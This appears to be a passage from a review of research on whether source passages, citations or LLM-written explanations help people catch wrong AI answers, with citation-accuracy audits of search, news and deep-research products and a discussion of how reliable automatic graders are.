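If a parent doubts an answer about honey, the system could link to the health service's whole leaflet, show the three paragraphs that mention honey, or write a short explanation of why the answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, point to products that use the first two approaches. Perplexity and Google link to full pages, while Elicit, which extracts data from research papers, shows the passages closest to its answer. Both approaches give the parent text that the model did not write. An explanation is quicker to read, but if the answer is based on a misreading of the leaflet, the explanation probably will be too.

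### Ten paragraphs or one explanation

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared source passages with generated explanations on a fact-checking task. Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten paragraphs, about 1,900 words, that a search program had retrieved from Wikipedia. A third saw a verdict and a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same ten paragraphs, and a fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth saw two texts by ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

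ChatGPT judged 78 per cent of the claims correctly. The last two overall figures in the table are weighted averages of the other columns.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% |
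| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | about 69% |

Passages and explanations seemed equally good overall, and people spent 1.0 minutes per claim with explanations, compared with 2.5 with passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help.

The passages did not help much on those claims either, since 54 per cent is barely better than guessing. Their main advantage was that they did not mislead readers. Missing evidence explains only part of the low accuracy. The ten paragraphs contained everything needed to judge 81.5 per cent of the claims, and the accuracy rates that Si and colleagues report imply that about 32 of ChatGPT's 44 mistakes were on such claims. Readers usually had the evidence they needed and still often reached the wrong verdict.

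When people who saw only an explanation caught a mistake, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one claim said that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, but then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

People shown both the passages and the explanation spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they apparently read the passages. But they correctly judged only 43 per cent of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. That is lower than with passages alone, although with 16 people in a group the difference could be due to chance.

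Showing readers arguments for both sides reduced overreliance but also lowered accuracy on the claims that ChatGPT had labeled correctly. ChatGPT could often produce a convincing argument for a false claim. For example, when the claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers, which is false, the supporting text repeated the ranking as fact. The opposing text correctly put him fifth, but a reader without the source passages could not tell which text was right.

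These explanations came from GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may not be easier to spot. Zhu and colleagues applied their balanced measure, which counts wrong answers as heavily as right ones, to seven models ranging from small open ones to Grok-4. The more accurate models tended to score lower, and most of the drop came on wrong answers. This is only indirect evidence about people, because the raters were LLMs and a strong model's errors may fall on harder questions. Adding information from outside the original justification, such as the result of an external fact-check, raised the scores, but rewording the justifications or adding statements of confidence did not.

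### Checking extracted facts against an article

Irons and colleagues tested all three options on checking data that an AI has extracted from documents, a task many people now do at work. Their 162 participants, all in the United States, reviewed 15 answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers filled in five fields, such as a study's location and main finding. A small open model from OpenAI had extracted the answers correctly, so the researchers also had it write plausible wrong versions. About 30 per cent of the answers participants saw were wrong. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the correct location was Scotland and the wrong one was Alberta, Canada.

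One group of 54 could open the whole article as a PDF. Another could open the three paragraphs that best matched the answer according to BM25, the keyword search method that SuRe also used. The third could open an explanation written by the same model. If A is the share of answers that a group accepted, C is its accuracy and exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong, then the share of wrong answers accepted is

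b = 0.5 + (A − C) / 0.6

The last two columns of the table come from this formula and the matching one for right answers.

| What people could open | Seconds per answer | Accuracy (C) | Answers accepted (A) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 84% | 19% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 98% | 60% |

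The differences in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but Irons and colleagues found that people with explanations caught significantly fewer wrong answers than either other group. Overall accuracy does not reflect this because people with explanations also accepted nearly all of the right answers. The share of right answers accepted exceeded the share of wrong answers accepted by about 65 percentage points with the article or the passages, but by only 39 with explanations. The passages therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the whole article did, and in less time, though they also made people more inclined to reject answers.

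Irons and colleagues told the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether or not it was. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. This description probably increased overreliance, because people who believe a second system has checked for errors have a fairly good reason to accept the answers it approves.

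For some wrong answers, the model explained why the answer was incorrect instead of justifying it as instructed, and the researchers kept these explanations in the experiment. They presumably helped people reject those answers, so people probably accepted more than 60 per cent of the wrong answers that the model did justify. The experiment is good evidence about one-sided justifications, but weaker evidence about a model that is asked neutrally whether an answer is right.

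The planted errors may also have made it easier to spot wrong answers from the passages. The search used the words of the answer, so if no paragraph about a Scottish grouse mentions Alberta, the missing match suggests that the answer is wrong. A model's real mistakes may share more words with the document, so the retrieved paragraphs would seem to support them more.

For the two simple fields, location and technology, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For the other three fields, which required a list or a summary, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.08). People with explanations accepted more of these longer answers than people with the article did, and people with passages accepted fewer.

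Irons and colleagues suggest that people rejected answers that they could not confirm from three paragraphs. That would be reasonable given incomplete evidence, but it means a correct summary of a whole article can look unsupported next to an excerpt. The analysis by answer type was exploratory, and all 15 answers came from three articles.

### Evidence one click away

In both of these experiments, people given only explanations could not see the source. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave everyone the source and varied the explanation. Each of their 208 participants assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites, alongside a verdict and a certainty score from a mid-sized open model. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click buttons on the same screen to open two evidence documents, which were shown without their publishers' names. One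 group also read an explanation of the verdict, a second read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the score restated in a sentence. Participants then chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

In pilot sessions, participants read the documents so closely that they often ignored the AI. To redirect their attention, Warren and colleagues changed the task and added a five-minute limit per claim. In the main experiment, 64 per cent of participants still opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. By contrast, most people in the experiment with the fictional assistant Theta never opened a link. Warren and colleagues think much of this difference came from putting the documents on the same screen, though a fact-checking task may also encourage people to check.

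| What people saw besides the evidence | Opened every document | Used correct predictions | Used wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Explanations reduced how much people read, but none of the differences in how they used the predictions was statistically significant. The explanations may have been adequate substitutes for some of the reading. They quoted the documents and related each quotation to the verdict, and several participants wrote that this helped them spot faulty logic. Alternatively, the people who skipped documents may have been those who would have gained least from reading them.

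The uncertainty explanations were not always easy to follow. One was about the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build, which the model judged false with 31 per cent certainty. The explanation quoted the same headline twice, once as a reason for more certainty and once for less.

Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can see the evidence. That is plausible, but every participant had access to the evidence, so the experiment cannot show that the evidence prevented overreliance. Participants may also have chosen "Do more research" when they were unsure, because it is a safer choice than calling the AI wrong. A stronger test would hide the documents from half the participants and change nothing else.

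### Citations as signals of trust

Most people who see a citation do not open it, but it can still affect them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. The answers covered nine search queries, including how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime, and only some participants saw them with reference links. The links increased trust in the answers and willingness to share them, and it made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented. An invalid link cannot make an answer more accurate, so the extra trust had no basis in the evidence. Participants did not judge whether the answers were right, so the experiment can't show how many errors the links led people to accept.

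In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations, including irrelevant ones, affect trust. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had no citations, one or five. Some participants saw links to pages that a web search had found for the answer, while others saw links drawn at random from other people's questions. The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

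According to the abstract, the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random", but the published figures support this only weakly. In the regression, having a citation raised trust by 0.39 points and a random one lowered it by 0.27, leaving an increase of about 0.13 over no citation. A rough calculation that treats all ratings as independent gives a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way, so random citations may have had no effect. Relevant citations clearly increased trust.

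People checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. A check meant hovering over the citation number, which revealed the web address, so some checks may have been accidental. In the published version, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, answers whose random citations people had checked scored 7.55, about the same as answers with no citations. Ding and colleagues treat checking as a sign of distrust. That seems right, because people who already doubted an answer would be more likely to check it, and the data cannot show that checking lowered anyone's trust. More worryingly, people who had checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

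A pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, also recorded decisions. When participants opened a citation, they adopted the answer 58 per cent of the time if the page matched it and 16 per cent if the page was about something else. Overall, they adopted answers with matching and mismatched citations at nearly the same rate (60 and 55 per cent). With only six participants, these figures are only suggestive. Half of the answers were right, and rejecting a right answer because its citation is irrelevant is understandable but still a mistake.

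### Stated trust and correct decisions

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) comes closer to relating trust to answer quality. Twenty-one crowdworkers compared pairs of answers, one based on relevant passages and the other deliberately weaker, and said which they trusted more. They then saw the same pair with one of three kinds of explanation: a list of supporting passages, links from each statement to its source, or a note on which aspects of the topic the answer left out. They chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and 165 of 300 with them.

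But every explanation was truthful by design. A weaker answer might carry a warning that it had "no traceable origin" or that it covered only one aspect of the topic. The result shows that people respond to an accurate warning, but a deployed system often cannot identify which of its answers need one. The sample is also narrower than the 300 comparisons suggest, because six workers completed 30 of the 50 sets of tasks. Even with the warnings, workers failed to choose the better answer almost half the time. Some preferred the weaker one because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and some saw no need for sources on a question of opinion.

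In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people given explanations accepted far more wrong answers than people given the article or passages, but the three groups trusted their supporting material about equally. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the article 5.7, the passages 5.5 and the explanations 5.7. Their trust in the AI that produced the answers did differ, at 5.4 with explanations and just over 4 with the other aids. The number of answers a person accepted was correlated with trust in the AI (0.57) but not with trust in the supporting material (0.06). Errors were equally common in all three groups, so the explanations had made the same system seem more reliable.

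Warren and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more reported using its explanations more often, and that people who trusted it less made more use of the evidence. The correlations are weak (0.26 and −0.29) and do not show whether the trust or the use came first. For example, people may consult the evidence because they already distrust the AI, or they may lose trust in the AI after reading the evidence.

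### What the time buys

A reader checking 100 answers like those in the CSIRO experiment, 30 of them wrong, would save about 13 minutes by reading explanations instead of passages. The reader would also accept about 12 more wrong answers and reject about 10 fewer right ones. The time saving is approximate because Irons and colleagues timed only correct judgments.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong, as it did with the exam problems. The next table repeats that calculation using these three groups' acceptance rates.

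| What people could open | Accuracy, half of the answers right | Accuracy, 70% right | Accuracy, 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 82% | 86% | 89% |
| Three passages | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Explanation | 69% | 81% | 92% |

Explanations do better than passages once the system is right about 74 per cent of the time. The same calculation on the data of Si and colleagues gives a threshold of about 70 per cent. Many current systems are more accurate than that on ordinary questions, which might seem to favour explanations.

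If a question-answering system is right 90 per cent of the time, a user who accepts every answer unread will judge 90 per cent of them correctly. Reading the explanations would raise that score to about 92 per cent, and reading the source passages would lower it to about 84 per cent. People check answers to find the wrong ones, though, and this score counts both kinds of mistake equally. In a hundred answers, ten of them wrong, a reader of explanations would accept about six wrong answers and reject about two right ones. A reader of passages would accept about two wrong answers and reject about 14 right ones.

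The choice therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. When the system is right 90 per cent of the time, passages are the better aid if accepting a wrong answer is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one. For the whole article, the threshold is about two. These thresholds come from one experiment with planted errors and assume that acceptance rates stay fixed. For advice on giving honey to a baby, the ratio is far above three, because someone who needlessly doubts a right answer only has to call a nurse.

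## Audits of deployed systems: whether citations support the answers

Source passages can help a reader catch a wrong answer only if they come from a page relevant to the question. Researchers ensured this in the user experiments, but in a deployed product the system chooses the links. Audits measure how often the linked pages contain the answer's claims.

### How auditors score an answer

Auditors send a set of questions to a product and save each answer with its links. They split the answer into statements, open the cited pages and grade how well each page supports its statement. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that later audits have adapted. (This is not the team behind CRAFT.)

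citation recall = statements fully supported by their own citations / all statements about the world

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" requires a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

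Suppose a system gives this invented four-sentence answer about honey.

| Sentence | Cited page | What the page supports |
|---|---|---|
| Do not give honey to a baby under twelve months. | Health service | All of it |
| Honey can carry bacteria that cause infant botulism, which makes babies weak and constipated. | Health service; hospital leaflet | The cause; the symptoms |
| Baking the honey does not make it safe. | Beekeeper's site | Nothing |
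| Most children can have honey after their first birthday. | None | |

Citations fully support only the first two of the four sentences, so recall is 50 per cent. Three of the four citations help to support their sentences, so precision is 75 per cent. Neither measure reflects the fact that all four sentences are true.

A system can easily score well on either measure alone. One that cited every page on the web for every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. If it instead cited a single supporting page for one sentence in four and nothing for the rest, it would have perfect precision but a recall of 25 per cent.

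### Four search engines in 2023

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues collected answers from four products that wrote cited answers to search queries. The 1,450 queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four crowdworkers graded the answers and also rated how helpful and informative each one seemed, from 1 to 5.

| Product | Recall | Precision | Perceived usefulness |
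|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

Products with more accurate citations seemed less useful (correlation −0.96). Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains this. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely paraphrased pages about biological evolution. The pages supported its response, which didn't answer the question.

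They conclude that responses that seem more helpful are often those with inaccurate citations. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it rests on four averages, one per product, that differ by less than 0.3 on the usefulness scale. It cannot show whether the more helpful-looking answers within a single product had worse citations.

### Medical, news and deep-research products

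*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50 to 90 per cent of answers lacked full support from the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. The scoring was fairly lenient about citation placement. An earlier version of the work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), counted a statement as supported if any source in the same answer supported it.

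The largest audit of news answers is the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Professional journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant problem and 31 per cent had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions. These are shares of whole answers, so they are not comparable with citation recall or precision.

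The average for sourcing is a poor guide to any of the four products because Gemini did much worse than the others. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, 72 per cent of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25 per cent for each of the others. If each product contributed the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17 per cent. ASIS also compares the results with a BBC study from February 2025, in which 51 per cent of answers had significant problems. The comparable figure in the new study was 37 per cent, apparently for the BBC's share of the answers only.

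Deep-research products search many times and then write a long report. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public search and deep-research modes on 303 questions and reported results as of 27 August 2025. GPT-5 judged whether each source supported each statement. The last column of the table covers only statements relevant to the question.

| Product and mode | Citations that support their statement | Statements that no listed source supports |
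|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat, deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5, web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's reports averaged about six citations, and if 58 per cent of those were accurate, a typical report should have contained three or four supported statements, but the last column shows almost none. Perhaps the accurate citations were mostly attached to statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant. The paper's text also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3 per cent, ten points below the figure in its table. GPT-5's deep-research mode did best on both measures, and that result is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

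Auditors also have to decide how to count links that don't open. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out about 15 per cent of the pages because their software could not read them. This is reasonable for paywalled articles, but leaving out pages that never existed overstates precision. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) puts the share of fabricated web addresses at 3 to 13 per cent. If a system invents one link in ten and 80 per cent of its real links support their statements, its precision is 72 per cent, but an audit that drops dead links will report 80 per cent.

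### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Google places AI Overviews, short cited answers written by a Gemini model, above its search results. Two audits reached very different figures for them: *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026; not the Xu who trained search agents) and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026). Neither paper gives the version of Gemini.

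| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 13 March to 21 April 2026 | 16 to 18 September 2026 |
| Questions | 55,393 trending searches, about half on sport | 3,611 health questions, averaging 44 words |
| Overviews returned | 7,583 | 3,481 |
| Items graded | 98,020 single claims | 12,175 cited statements |
| Compared with | Every page the overview cites | The pages cited for that statement |
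| Grader | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi, a small classifier |
| Supported | 89.0% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

The second audit's questions come from HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, and are longer than most searches, which may explain some of the gap. Health as a topic does not explain it, because health overviews had the best support of any category in the first audit (94.8 per cent), though there were only 74 of them.

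The scoring rules probably explain a good deal more. Suppose the hospital leaflet in the honey example also says that baking does not destroy the bacteria's spores. The third sentence is then supported by a page the answer cites, but not by the page linked beside it. It passes under the rule of Xu and colleagues. They would also split the sentence about botulism into two claims, so the answer would score four out of five, or 80 per cent, while its citation recall would still be 50 per cent. Both audits could therefore be roughly right. Most of what an overview states may appear on some page it cites, while a reader who follows the link beside a sentence often doesn't find it there.

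Xu and colleagues found that 7.0 per cent of claims did not appear on any of the cited pages they could read, a cited page contradicted 2.7 per cent, and the sources disagreed about another 1.4 per cent. These failures were concentrated in some of the overviews, and 41.9 per cent of all overviews had none. If the failures had fallen at random, only about a quarter of overviews with twelve claims, the median number, would have had none.

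Some of these failures were due to the audit's methods rather than to Google. Only 48.2 per cent of claims about climate passed, mostly because overviews gave a current temperature or forecast and the weather page had changed by the time the auditors saved it. The auditors also did not collect social media posts. If those posts supported every failed claim in the overviews that cited them, the overall failure rate would drop from 11.0 to about 5.3 per cent.

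Agnoli and colleagues counted uncited statements separately. Google attached no citation to 4,996 factual statements, and including them lowers the share with support. If 56.7 per cent of the 12,175 graded statements had support, then about 40 per cent of the two groups combined did, which is the closest figure to citation recall. This leaves out 2,618 statements for which at least one cited page was unreadable and no readable page gave support. When the auditors classed a question as high-risk, 17.6 per cent of Overviews cited nothing, compared with 6.4 per cent when they classed it as low-risk.

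### How well automatic graders agree with people

Grading by hand is slow (crowdworkers in the 2023 audit took about four minutes per answer), so most later audits use either an entailment model, also called a natural language inference model, or an LLM judge with written instructions. If the audited system quotes its sources, ordinary software can check the wording of the quotations. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tested fourteen models on 222 clinical questions, first checked that each quotation appeared word for word in its source, then used an LLM to judge whether the quotation supported the claim.

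A grader's errors can shift the result of an audit considerably, but a sample graded by people allows a correction. Agnoli and colleagues graded 100 statements by hand and found support for 67. HallOumi accepted 51 of those 67 (76.1 per cent) and also 3 of the 33 that people had rejected (9.1 per cent). If it makes errors at the same rates everywhere, then

true rate = (observed rate − 0.091) / (0.761 − 0.091) = (0.471 − 0.091) / 0.670 = 0.567

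This reproduces their corrected figure, which has a wide 95 per cent interval (45.3 to 68.6 per cent) because the correction depends on only 100 statements.

Annual evaluations run by TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, provide a much larger comparison. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, human assessors and GPT-4o graded how well cited passages supported sentences from 45 systems: full support (1), partial support (0.5) or no support (0). To save money, they graded only the first passage cited for each sentence. The honey answer would get 1, 0.5 and 0 for its three cited sentences, giving it a weighted precision of 50 per cent and a weighted recall of 37.5 per cent.

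GPT-4o agreed with the assessors who worked from scratch 56 per cent of the time, but chance alone would produce about 34 per cent agreement, given how often each of the three grades was used. This gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o also tended to give higher grades than these assessors did.

| Grade, for the same 6,742 pairs | Human assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 41% | 46% |
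| Partial support | 25% | 36% |
| No support | 35% | 18% |
| Average score | 0.53 | 0.64 |

GPT-4o and the human assessors ranked the 45 systems in a similar order, with rank correlations above 0.79. An LLM judge can thus show which system cites better, but its percentages depend on how strict it is. The human grades are also imperfect. When another person regraded some of the disputed cases that had been graded from scratch, they agreed with GPT-4o 51 per cent of the time and with the first assessor 31 per cent, so all three grades differed in nearly a fifth of these cases.

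Other audits report higher agreement between automatic graders and people, but on easier or smaller tests. The automatic grader in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* agreed with the consensus of three physicians 88 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues' grader matched people on 98 of 100 claims, 20 for each of its five labels. However, it labelled 85 per cent of all claims "clear", meaning that a source states the claim directly, and one of the 20 checks of that label found an error. With only 20 checks, the true error rate for "clear" could be as high as about a quarter, so the figure of 11.0 per cent for unsupported claims is less certain than a sample of 98,020 suggests.

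The measured share of unsupported citations also depends on the judge. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions, includes an audit of 4,649 real citations by three open models. One LLM judge found that 15.9 per cent of the cited papers did not support the claim, while a second put the share at 10.6 per cent. Judges also have biases, so an audit should name its judge and publish a sample of human grades beside the judge's.

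### What a citation audit cannot establish

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. A citation audit checks only the first two, so a link to a parenting blog can pass even if the blog's advice is dangerous.

Agnoli and colleagues tested whether overviews with a larger share of supported statements were also more accurate. GPT-4.1 scored the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question, and the scores had almost no correlation with that share (0.01). Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them (40.4 against 39.2 per cent of the available points). For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named at least one false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2 per cent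 of the overviews made such a claim.

One possible explanation is that Gemini answered mostly from its training and attached the links afterwards. Another is that the pages were out of date or incomplete, so following them closely did not improve the answers. Agnoli and colleagues say their data cannot separate these explanations, and that doing so would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval. An audit of finished answers therefore cannot detect post-rationalization, or show whether anyone opens the links.

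### What an auditor needs on record

An outside auditor sees only the question, the answer and the links, and has to fetch the pages later, when some of them, such as weather pages, may have changed. To check an answer fairly, the auditor needs the text of each page as it was when the system read it. Xu and colleagues ask companies to give researchers this data through interfaces built for auditing, because their own 40-day study took a great deal of engineering.

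To find out what the answer depended on, an auditor needs more:

- the question exactly as the system received it, with the date and settings
- every retrieved passage, including those the answer does not cite
- the answer and the rationale as the user saw them, with each citation tied to its statement
- the version of the model, so that someone can run it again with a passage edited or removed

The uncited passages matter because the answer may have come from one of them. So does the model version, since a rerun on a newer model would not test the system that gave the answer.

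Deep-research systems need a longer record, because several components handle a fact before the user reads it. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators traced sentences in finished reports back through the plan, each research component's notes and the system's list of verified web addresses. Suppose a report cites the health service for the claim that babies can have honey from eight months. If the research note has "twelve months", the component that wrote the report introduced the error. If the note already has "eight months", the error came earlier, and the saved page will show whether the research component misread it.
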